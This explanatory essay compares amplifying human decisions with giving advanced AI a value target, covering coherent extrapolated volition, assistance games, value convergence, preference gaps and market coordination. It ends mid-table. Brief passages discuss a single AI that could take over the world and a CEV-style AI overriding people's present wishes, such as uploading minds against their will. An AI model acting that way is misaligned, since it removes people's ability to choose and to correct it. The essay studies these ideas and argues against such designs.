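# Amplifying human decisions as an alternative to specifying values for advanced AI

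## What does it mean to amplify people's decisions instead of specifying values?

Decision amplification is an approach to AI safety in which people use AI tools to understand their situation, weigh their options and reach agreements, but still make the choices themselves. It is an alternative to value specification, the older approach of setting the goal an advanced AI should pursue, either by stating it outright or by giving a procedure for working it out. Both are responses to the worry that a very capable AI with the wrong goal could do enormous damage, and that nobody knows how to write down the right one.

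A dispute over water illustrates the difference. Seven US states and Mexico share the Colorado River, which no longer carries enough water for all of them. The states tried to negotiate their own rules but still had not agreed on them in September 2026 (Winslow, *U.S. and Mexico strike Colorado River deal*, 2026). By then the US Interior Department (2026) had issued operating guidelines for 2027 and 2028. These require Arizona, California and Nevada to cut their combined use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, according to Wallace's *New Colorado River rules require Lower Basin cutbacks* (2026). (An acre-foot covers an acre of land a foot deep, about 1,230 cubic metres.) The guidelines impose no mandatory cuts on Colorado, and opponents can still challenge the decision in court (KUNC, *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules*, 2026).

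Suppose that an AI divides the water instead. Its designers have to give it an objective, for instance to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\, b_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le W,$$

where $x_i$ is the water that user $i$ receives, $b_i$ is the benefit that user gets from it, $w_i$ is the weight the designers put on that user, and $W$ is all the water there is. Take two users, a city and a farm district, and let each one's benefit grow with the logarithm of its water, so that every extra acre-foot matters a little less. With equal weights, each gets half. Double the city's weight and the city gets two-thirds. The AI may well predict rainfall and crop yields better than any official, but no measurement of the river settles whether the city's weight should be one or two.

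Now suppose that the parties keep the decision and get better tools. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a set of proposals from a research organisation, describes tools that might include on-request forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters, scenario planning, briefings for a particular decision, automated negotiation through a neutral system that can work with confidential information, and cheap arbitration. The manager of a small irrigation district could ask what each proposal would do to the reservoirs after three dry winters. The district could tell the neutral system, in confidence, how much its farmers would need to be paid to leave their hay fields unplanted in a drought. If the city has privately told the system that it would pay more than that, the system can propose the trade, and the farmers and the city council vote on it.

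In this version, nobody has to state how much a farm is worth compared with a suburb. The bargain still weights them in a sense, since the outcome depends on who holds the older water rights and who can wait longer. The tools also don't guarantee a bargain. Forethought concedes that deep disagreements about values might remain, in which case the river would still need a federal decision.

### Giving an AI a target

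Designers can specify values in two ways. In direct specification, they work out what people value and write it into the AI, as with the weights on the city and the farms. In indirect specification, they give the AI a procedure for finding the values. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 14*, which summarises part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the famous example of the direct method. It describes the indirect method, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity, as "outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI".

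The best-known indirect specification is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. CEV applies the same reasoning to everyone. The AI predicts what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together, and it acts where those predicted wishes agree. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent. Where the prediction becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

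Yudkowsky intends coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting point. It could be replaced with another procedure, a constitution, or no AI at all if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored that. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that "[t]he decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers have to write a first procedure precise enough to run, and the AI then pursues whatever that procedure outputs.

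The diamond example also shows how decision amplification differs from CEV. Yudkowsky's list of things a helper could do for Fred includes advising him to ask for box B, opening both boxes so that he can look, and handing him box B. The first two are decision amplification, while the third is a small-scale version of CEV because the helper acts on a prediction of what Fred would have said.

Between friends, Yudkowsky prefers the modest kind of help, in which Fred hears the argument and his decision stands even if he still disagrees. Yudkowsky rejects this standard for a superhuman AI. In his view, an AI that explains why a wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when Fred insists has not helped Fred. This is a central disagreement with decision amplification, under which informed people will sometimes insist on a bad choice and other people are relied on to limit the damage with their own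 tools, votes and vetoes. That risk is much easier to accept if nobody owns a superhuman AI that grants wishes.

In an assistance game, the AI instead starts out unsure what a person wants and learns it by working alongside them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game for a human and a robot who receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state of the world $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human cares about. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it observes what the human does. The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better estimate of $\theta$ raises the reward they share.

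Suppose a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone with $\theta = 0.52$ slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them. A robot that starts with no assumption about which item the person prefers, and assumes they chose as they would alone, infers a clear preference and makes 90 more paperclips, for a total reward of about 47.8. If the person instead gives up a little immediate reward and makes one of each to show that the preference is weak, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

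In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' design, the robot can learn and the person can correct it, but from the start it has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human." It is uncertain only about what that reward is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function (a single numerical scale that ranks every outcome) a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one at all.

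Assistance games do produce useful helpers. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than $10^{400}$ possible structures the player had in mind. With a simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. When a player broke a block or two of a wall that was too high, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

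But each game had a goal house before it began, and the reward was based on how many steps away from it the players were. The parties on the Colorado have no goal fixed in advance, and they find out what they would accept partly by bargaining. They also have reasons to bluff. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that serves many people by maximising the sum of their payoffs, and warned that those people may gain by misleading it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the basic design to repeated encounters, but still assumes a human who holds the preferences privately and an assistant that must act on them.

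### Leaving the choice with people

Decision amplification rests on three claims: knowledge of values stays with people, it lies scattered among them, and better tools make their choices safer.

In CEV and in assistance games, an AI gets information about people's values and then acts on it. In decision amplification, the AI gives people forecasts and options, and they use their own values to decide. One reason to prefer this is that people's values may not exist in finished form for an AI to collect. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a farmer may have no settled price for leaving a field empty until someone makes an offer and the family talks it over.

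The scattering matters because no single person or office knows what the river means to everyone who depends on it. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) went some way toward this view. Its "coherent blended volition" combines the values of different groups, and the blend is broadly acceptable only if those groups agree, to some extent, that it keeps enough of what they care about. This gives people a say where CEV relies on prediction, but the blend is still a target for an AI. Under decision amplification, the farmers and the city make an agreement about water that lasts a few years, and they can reopen the matter when it expires.

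The claim about safety is the least secure of the three, because it is a prediction about how people behave. Forethought argues that humanity is developing AI with poor foresight, and that better forecasting and coordination would prevent "unforced errors", outcomes that nobody wanted and somebody could have foreseen. This is plausible, but the sketches describe tools that people might build and report no trials of them. Good forecasts would also help a city that plans to buy out its neighbours as much as one that wants a fair settlement.

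Designers still have to specify some things. A negotiation system has to keep secrets and report offers accurately, and somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest limiting what designers must specify by aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects negotiate and agree on. Specifying how a mediator should behave is far easier than specifying what the world should look like, but researchers disagree about whether very powerful AI would stay within such a role.

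### Early roots

This division of labour between people and computers is older than the worry about superintelligence. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares a decision. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what they meant. He also often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take. One man's diary is thin evidence, as Licklider acknowledged, but the problem is familiar, as when an irrigation district with no hydrologist considers only the proposals it is able to analyse.

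Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking, and guessed that this might take 10 years or 500. He expected people to supply the goals "at least in the early years". A temporary partnership is enough for an engineer who wants better science in the meantime, but it is less adequate as a way of keeping people safe, because the danger grows as machines become more capable.

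In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) looked beyond the computer to the whole system of a person and their tools, concepts, methods and training. Training matters because a reservoir forecast expressed in probabilities, however accurate, does little for a council whose members have never learned to read one.

### Two things it is easily confused with

Iterated amplification, a training scheme devised by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, has a similar name to decision amplification and uses some of the same methods. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI, each working on part of the problem. Developers then train a new AI to reproduce the assisted person's answers using less computation. Copies of the new AI become the helpers in the next round, in the hope that repeating the process makes the AI more capable while keeping it faithful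 to the person's judgment. This scheme uses the person's assisted judgment to train an AI, which decision amplification does not require. When an irrigation district votes with the help of good tools, for example, the vote itself settles how much water the district gives up. Developers could still use iterated amplification to build those tools.

Requiring a human sign-off is different from amplifying a human decision. Licklider described systems that began as attempts at full automation and fell short, so that people stayed on mainly to do what the engineers could not automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and observed that their operators were there more to help than to be helped. An official who receives one finished plan for the river, with an hour to approve it and no means of checking it, is in much the same position. The official signs the plan, but the choice happened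 earlier, when the software ranked the alternatives and discarded all but one. To amplify the official's decision, the tools would have to show the discarded plans and who loses under each, and let the official change the criteria and rerun the comparison. The official would also need enough time to refuse.

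## Why avoid giving an AI a single value target?

Even people who favour giving an AI a value target tend to reject a short list of principles. Yudkowsky explained why in the essay that proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Suppose that a person's motives add up like the terms of a sum,

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x),$$

and that programmers copy the first ten terms into a machine perfectly. The machine ignores the other 235. It might keep people from harm, for instance, by taking away their liberty. Human psychology is not really a sum, as Yudkowsky grants, but that only makes the copying harder.

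CEV avoids this problem because it draws its target from people's own wishes. To argue for leaving choices with people, one therefore has to show that a single target is a mistake even when it comes from what people want and the AI pursues it faithfully.

### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much work on AI alignment rests on a usually unstated assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence: given enough time, information and reasoning ability, and freedom from bias and coercion, rational people would end up with the same values. They argue, roughly, that a single target can represent everyone's values only if those values would converge in this way, and that nobody is entitled to assume they would, because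 many real disagreements survive education, information and time to think. They add that societies hold together despite these disagreements through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. They conclude that designers should build AI that helps people live with conflict, and stop looking for an ethic that would end it.

Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption of convergence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers who replace that axiom still get a consistent geometry that suits the surface of a sphere better than a flat page. Leibo and colleagues think AI safety can likewise do without convergence. They list ideas of fairness from different cultures, including equal shares, shares according to need, reward for effort, and respect for an established order. Each would divide the Colorado River differently. Respect for an established order would favour whoever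 holds the oldest water rights, while need might favour a growing city. The parties could agree on every fact about the river and still disagree about which idea of fairness to use.

Managing conflict sometimes requires coercion. A losing party may accept a judge's ruling out of respect for the court, but Leibo and colleagues also mention school desegregation after the *Brown v. Board of Education* ruling, which many people obeyed only because the US government forced them to. Enforcing the ruling still required someone to decide that segregation was worth fighting over.

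They also make a stronger claim than they need to. They decline to assume that people will converge even on questions that look factual, because they regard standards of evidence as products of culture like any other norm. This is awkward for decision amplification, since a reservoir forecast helps a negotiation only if both sides can come to believe it. But they accept that better information and discussion can resolve some disagreements, which is enough for a forecasting tool to be useful.

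Whether people's values would converge depends partly on how reflection would change them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Most people have done little moral reflection, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more.

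The comparison depends on the kind of walk. If each person's view moves in independent random steps of typical size $\sigma$, the typical gap between two people after $n$ steps is $\sigma\sqrt{2n}$, or about $141\sigma$ after 10,000 steps. If good arguments also pull each view towards a common point, closing a tenth of the remaining distance at every step, the gap levels off at about $3.2\sigma$, however long people go on thinking. People who expect convergence think good arguments have this effect.

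Some evidence suggests that people's values converge. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and values tend to shift in similar directions as societies industrialise. Many moral disagreements are also partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Forethought doubts that this agreement would last. Health is useful for almost any goal, so people who want as much pleasure as possible and people who want their preferences satisfied can both campaign for hospitals. With enough technology, the first group might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which nobody has meaningful preferences left to satisfy. Some agreement also results from pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation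 against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, careful thinkers could converge on them but might not act on them, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity and don't. If they don't, it is hard to see why everyone would come to agree. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total of pleasure over pain, would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Forethought concludes that widespread convergence is unlikely even in good conditions.

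This conclusion matters most for a value target that has to settle every question. Forethought asks about the best possible use of whole galaxies. It also imagines ranked lists of improvements based on two different moral views. Both lists start with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and they differ only much further down. An AI working through the shared items would not need people to agree on the rest.

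Yudkowsky designed CEV to do something like this. The word "coherent", as Yudkowsky explains it, does not predict that people's extrapolated wishes will agree, and where they don't, the AI keeps acceptable options open. In the original essay it also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. (These safeguards are less firm than they look, because in the same essay Yudkowsky decides that strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the starting rules altogether.)

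So Leibo and colleagues are only partly right to treat CEV as an example of their axiom. CEV can accommodate a good deal of disagreement, but it assumes that when the AI's picture of people's wiser selves conflicts with what the actual people say, the wiser selves should take priority. The less those wiser selves agree, the more decisions CEV leaves to actual people, who then need a way to make those decisions.

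### Preferences with gaps in them

A target also has to take a form that a machine can use, usually a utility function. For any two options $A$ and $B$, a utility function gives either $u(A) > u(B)$, $u(A) < u(B)$, or $u(A) = u(B)$. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences are often incomplete, so no utility function can represent them exactly. They describe someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. They call this a preferential gap and cite empirical studies that have found such gaps.

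A small bonus shows the difference between a gap and a tie. Let $A$ be emigrating, and let $A^+$ be emigrating with an extra 100 dollars. If $A$ and $B$ were tied, the bonus would make emigrating the better option, because $u(A) = u(B)$ and $u(A^+) > u(A)$ imply $u(A^+) > u(B)$. Someone facing a gap could be offered the 100 dollars and remain just as torn.

An AI that learns from behaviour can easily miss this. Many such systems assume that the probability of a choice $c$ depends on its expected utility,

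$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right),$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that people choose more reliably. Suppose that people in the emigrant's position split evenly between going and staying. Under this formula, an even split means that the two options have equal utility. An AI that maximised the utility it had inferred would then send everyone abroad for 100 dollars each.

The argument is sound, but it is a stronger objection to single-number values than to value targets in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several repairs, one of which gives each option a range of values. If staying is worth between 4 and 7 and emigrating between 5 and 6, the ranges overlap, so the AI ranks neither option above the other. Raising the range for emigrating by 0.1 doesn't change this. A target of this kind can leave some options unranked, but it then needs a rule for what the AI should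 do when it has to choose between them.

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2025), in the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, describes two options as on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Giving to Oxfam or to the Against Malaria Foundation might be an example, if an extra 100 mosquito nets would not settle the choice. Chang argues that a person has to decide between such options, and that a prediction of the person's decision is no substitute.

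More information does not always settle which option is better. Someone who has just tasted two teas is the authority on which one tastes better to them right now, and can still find that neither does. Vague language is not always the problem either. People can decide whether an odd vehicle counts as a bus by choosing a definition, but nobody should decide a child's foster placement that way.

Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can drift into one or commit to one. Committing means putting oneself behind an option, which can make it the best option for that person when it was not before. For example, someone choosing between three possible partners can make a life with one of them the best life by committing to it. This new value comes from the commitment, so it does not exist until the person commits. Even a machine that could predict the commitment perfectly would therefore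 be wrong to act as though it had already happened.

Chang applies this to hiring. A machine finds two leading candidates: Arun is highly productive, while Bing is more creative and better in a team. The machine flags the choice as hard and passes it to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity on the firm's behalf, the machine raises the weight on productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later applicants. But if the committee only pretends to commit, the machine will treat some later choices as easy when they are hard by the committee's real values, and will flag others as hard when the committee would find them easy.

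If Chang is right that commitments create value, CEV's safeguards are too narrow. Yudkowsky would have the AI wait when people's future decisions are hard to predict, but on Chang's view it should sometimes wait even when they are easy to predict. If hidden facts settle hard choices instead, a good enough prediction could capture everything that a commitment would add, although Chang argues that machines able to flag hard cases would be useful even on other accounts of why those cases are hard. Chang's view of commitment also applies only to hard choices and does little to settle disputes between people. For example, a farm family that commits to staying on its land may change what is best for the family, but its commitment doesn't give the city a reason to send it more water.

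### One person, several wishes

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, describe a difficulty that arises even with only one person. They model a person as a set of parts that want different things, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns the parts' wishes into action. "What the person wants" could then mean the output of that process, the wishes of the parts, or the output of an improved version of the process. Aligning an AI with a person requires choosing one of these, at least implicitly, and each choice can lead to results that the person would hate. A target defined as "what people want" therefore leaves open a choice that may determine the outcome.

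Suppose the AI follows the output of $\Sigma$, and someone asks it to help them be more productive at work. The AI might notice that friends, family, sports and art compete for this person's attention, and try to make the person care less about them. Now suppose the AI serves the parts directly, and someone asks it to choose a holiday destination for them and their partner. The AI might simulate years of this person's inner debates, conclude that they would really like to leave their partner, and book somewhere horrible to cause a break-up. Giving every part more computing power doesn't obviously help, because some parts' wishes may be much easier to compute than others', and those parts could come to dominate.

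Yudkowsky has an answer for some cases in which a person's wishes conflict. In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI following CEV would act on the wishes of the future Fred who is horrified by the plan. This works because Fred's own standards rank his wishes. When a person's standards conflict as well, Kulveit and Hadshar expect many stable ways to resolve the conflict, perhaps infinitely many. They still regard CEV as "barking up the right tree", and object mainly that nobody has made it precise enough to train an AI on.

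Decision amplification faces the same difficulty. Leaving a choice with a person means accepting whatever $\Sigma$ produces that day, and a tool that makes someone more productive could crowd out their friends just as an autonomous AI could. The person might notice this and stop using the tool, unless it had also changed whether they minded.

### Humanity as a single agent

CEV, a sum of everyone's preferences and a worldwide referendum all treat humanity as one agent with its own wishes. This is a flaw in all of them if a group has wishes only through some procedure for combining its members' wishes, and different procedures give different results. In that case, whoever picks the procedure settles part of the answer, and the people who lose by it may get nothing in return. When one person's desires conflict, the same person at least lives with the whole result, so someone who gives up sleep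 for a promotion also gets the pay rise.

Majority voting provides a simple example, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose that three river users rank three plans:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | A | B | C |
| Farm district | B | C | A |
| Fishing town | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The river users as a group have no favorite plan, and the order in which they vote on the plans decides which one wins.

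More sophisticated procedures can be harsher. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several people with different beliefs. The machine's policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would look better to one person without looking worse to another. A machine with such a policy must, over time, give more priority to whoever's beliefs better predict what it observes.

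Take the earlier example of a city and a farm district, which get half the water each when their weights are equal. The city expects each year to be dry with probability 0.8, while the farmers put it at 0.4. After three dry years, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{w_{\text{city}}}{w_{\text{farm}}} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^3 = 8,$$

and the city gets eight-ninths of the water. Both sides would have preferred this arrangement to a permanent even split at the start, because each trusted its own forecasts. But the farmers need water as much as ever, and they have lost most of it for being bad at predicting the weather. Kulveit and Hadshar call the result "somewhat cruel". It also suggests a use for better tools, since the weights would not have moved if both sides had started from the same forecast.

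Yudkowsky mentions that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could lead to developments that might horrify people today, such as a future in which everyone has their mind uploaded to a computer "whether they like it or not". Someone who objected could not simply vote against it, because the AI would act on what it predicted people would want if they were wiser.

Yudkowsky rejects the alternative of starting with an AI that gives each individual their own extrapolated wish, because its designers would have to settle permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals' wishes affect each other. People could later use a collective procedure to adopt an individual one, but they could not use an individual procedure to adopt a collective one. An AI that served only an infant's own wishes might also never let it grow up, since a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult.

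This is a good reply to the claim that separating people's choices removes the need for common rules. Decision amplification also needs rules about who gets a say and when one person may affect another. People can make and revise those rules through ordinary law, so nobody has to get them permanently right on the first attempt. The objection to treating humanity as one agent is also weaker against a target that contains only a few prohibitions, since hardly anyone would object to a rule against turning the solar system into paperclips.

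### Amplifying moral mistakes

The best argument for an extrapolated target is that people today may be badly wrong about morality. Yudkowsky thinks that if Americans in 1800 had glimpsed America in 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage, and some might have doubted whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He wanted CEV to include the moral growth that people have not yet gone through, so that no one's present opinions, including the programmers', would be fixed permanently.

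Yudkowsky also defends coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as fair between people who despise each other's values. In his example, religious terrorists are about to program a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. An outsider would advise them not to trust their present convictions and to include everyone in the extrapolation. They would give an outsider the same advice, so Yudkowsky follows it himself. This is a strong reason for humility, but it doesn't establish CEV, because each side might equally advise the other to leave such decisions with the people they affect.

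Those people do not include everyone with something at stake. Forethought observes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 but was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Much past moral progress happened because mistreated people organised, protested and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. Better negotiation tools help those who can negotiate. An extrapolated target could in principle take account of everyone else, if wiser people would want it to.

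Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, think that aligning AI with human preferences is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, because humanity's moral record is so bad. They also examine a deeper reason for doubt, which comes from evolutionary debunking arguments. According to these arguments, people lack justification for their moral values because natural selection shaped those values, and it favoured whatever helped people to survive and reproduce, whether or not it was morally true. Similarly, someone might believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but the person would no longer have a good reason to hold it.

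Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial, but think they matter even if they are unsound, because they can reduce people's confidence in their moral views. The doubt extends beyond targets based on preferences to referendums, elected delegations and moral principles that philosophers choose by reflection, because people bring values with the same origins to all of them. If what people want is partly wrong, tools that make them better at getting it will spread the error. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* concludes that some ways of increasing humanity's power could do harm.

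Yudkowsky replies to a similar worry about CEV by asking what standard people fall short of. Anyone who condemns humanity is using a standard that came from a human mind, so it must be in people somewhere, and he proposes to draw it out by extrapolation. Argument, protest and experience can also draw it out, but they are slower, and a great deal of harm happens in the meantime.

### Bargains and threats

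These arguments count against having an AI pursue one fixed target. They do not yet show that leaving decisions to many people would work better, since people who choose separately also have incomplete preferences, conflicting desires and moral blind spots.

Trade between people with different values is the most hopeful possibility. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved, though neither has changed the other's mind. On a much larger scale, most people might turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave the other galaxies to a minority of utilitarians, which would give both groups almost everything they wanted.

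Letting people bargain also lets them make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Majority rule does not reliably prevent this, since a majority can ban something that matters little to it but enormously to a minority. The outcome of any bargain also depends on how much power each side has and what happens if the talks fail. Good forecasting and negotiation tools would help Annie and Bob find their deal, but could also be used by Alice to work out which threat would hurt Bob most.

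## Could civilization itself do the work of a value target?

People who want different things already make deals through markets, contracts, courts and elections. Some writers think this process, with better tools and better protection against force, could make a value target unnecessary. Their case draws on an old argument in economics about what a central planner can know.

### Scattered knowledge and prices

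The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, considered what it would take to plan an economy centrally. If the planners had every relevant fact, a settled ranking of what people want and a full list of the available means, planning would be a matter of logic. Hayek objected that nobody can have all this, because knowledge of the facts is scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, as is knowledge of the "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

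Much of this knowledge is mundane and short-lived. A shipper knows which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows of a machine standing idle. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he thought the "man on the spot" had to make the decisions that depend on small details, because statistics lose those details by lumping together things that differ in place and quality.

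That person also has to fit in with everyone else's plans, and Hayek thought prices make this possible. If a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and tin users everywhere economise. Some switch to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn. Almost none of them know why the price rose, and they don't need to. On the Colorado River, if farms and cities could freely lease water to each other, a dry winter would raise the price of a lease. A farmer who knows that one hay field barely pays would leave it unplanted, and a neighbour whose orchard would die without water would keep irrigating, without either having to explain their decision to a federal office.

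Prices still give some users more weight than others. Take the city and the farm district again, and suppose that each spends a fixed budget $m_i$ on water. User $i$ then gets

$$x_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\, W.$$

If the city has twice the farm district's budget, it gets two-thirds of the water, the same share it got when an AI's designers doubled the city's weight. In a market, nobody has to choose that weight, because it depends on how much money each side has. Hayek's argument about knowledge gives no reason to think the weight is fair.

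The argument also depends on local knowledge staying local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI is changing this. It can turn into data the skills and observations that people once carried in their heads, and process far more data than any human planner could. A local shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales records.

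Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a business such as a café chain, with a head office and two local managers. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning the neighbourhood's tastes, and no contract can fully specify that effort. If the knowledge stays in the manager's head, the manager should own the café and its ovens, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of ownership. Head office can't use the ovens without the knowledge, and a manager who could run the café without head office has more reason to learn.

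If AI lets head office obtain the knowledge, the advantage can shift. Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the ordinary return that the manager could earn alone. Central ownership gives the manager more reason to make an effort when

$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

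The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's earnings according to what each member adds to the possible smaller teams. If a manager working alone could earn a fifth of the return, central ownership is better once coordination multiplies the return by more than 1.6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less independence, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this.

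Their model weakens Hayek's point about facts more than his point about ends. Sales records capture tastes people already have, but not preferences they haven't formed yet, like the farm family's price for an empty field. A central AI that knew every field on the river would still have to ask the family or guess.

### A superintelligence without a goal

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann take a similar view of advanced AI in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. They describe civilization as a network of requests. A customer asks a shop for bread, the shop's software orders flour from a supplier, and a ministry asks a contractor for a bridge. More and more of the parties will be machines. Any party may respond badly or selfishly, but thousands of years of law and custom have tended to make the exchanges voluntary and useful to both sides.

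They argue that this network is already a superintelligence. In a thought experiment they take from earlier work by Miller and Eric Drexler, someone puts a living system in a box and passes problems and rewards through a window. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A person can solve many more problems, and an industrial civilization vastly more again. The test is generous because it counts only the problems that someone outside poses and rewards, and so leaves out the two world wars that the civilization behind Bell Labs also produced.

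Peterson and colleagues say that civilization has a tropism rather than a utility function, using the biological term for a tendency such as a plant's growth towards light. People usually agree to an exchange only if they expect to gain from it, so voluntary exchanges tend, imperfectly, towards Pareto improvements, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Peterson and colleagues conclude that people should "amplify the existing process of civilization" and defend it against anything that would replace it. They doubt that any designed utility function would clearly serve people better, or that the world would adopt one.

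Peterson and colleagues mainly criticize the plan to build a singleton, a single AI powerful enough to settle the world's main questions alone, and give it good values. They call this a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario at best. For much of history, political philosophers asked who should rule. Following Karl Popper, Peterson and colleagues think the subject advanced when people asked whether there had to be a single ruler. In their view, Yudkowsky and Bostrom have gone back to the old question, but want to build the perfect ruler instead of finding one. The plan also makes everyone's safety depend on answering moral questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years, and the technology may arrive before the answers do.

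Bostrom proposes the plan because he thinks one AI might improve so suddenly that it could take over the world, and its goal would then decide everything. Peterson and colleagues reply that developers with enough control to choose the AI's goal should also have enough control to prevent the takeover, by releasing many copies at once to serve different people's ends so that no copy could dominate the others. This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that developers will have that much control. But keeping many AIs in balance is a different task from giving one AI a goal, and developers might succeed at only one of them. The copies could also share the same flaw, and a developer ahead of its rivals would have to give up its lead.

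Peterson and colleagues take the US Constitution as their model because its framers aimed mainly to prevent tyranny. The framers set parts of the government against each other and accepted that the state would be slower and less efficient as a result. Peterson and colleagues call this "depessimizing", as opposed to optimizing. They think AI developers should do the same because the worst futures are so bad that just avoiding them would be an extraordinary success.

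### Keeping an agent to its instructions

A network of requests works only if the parties carry out the requests roughly as intended. Economists call the party who makes a request the principal and the party who acts on it the agent. The agent may be a person, a firm or a program. Peterson and colleagues list six techniques a principal can use to align an agent's decisions with the principal's interests. Suppose that Ann uses an AI to buy a plot of land.

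| Technique | What Ann could do |
|---|---|
| Select the agent | Choose a system with a good record |
| Inspect its internals | Ask an expert to examine the software before it runs |
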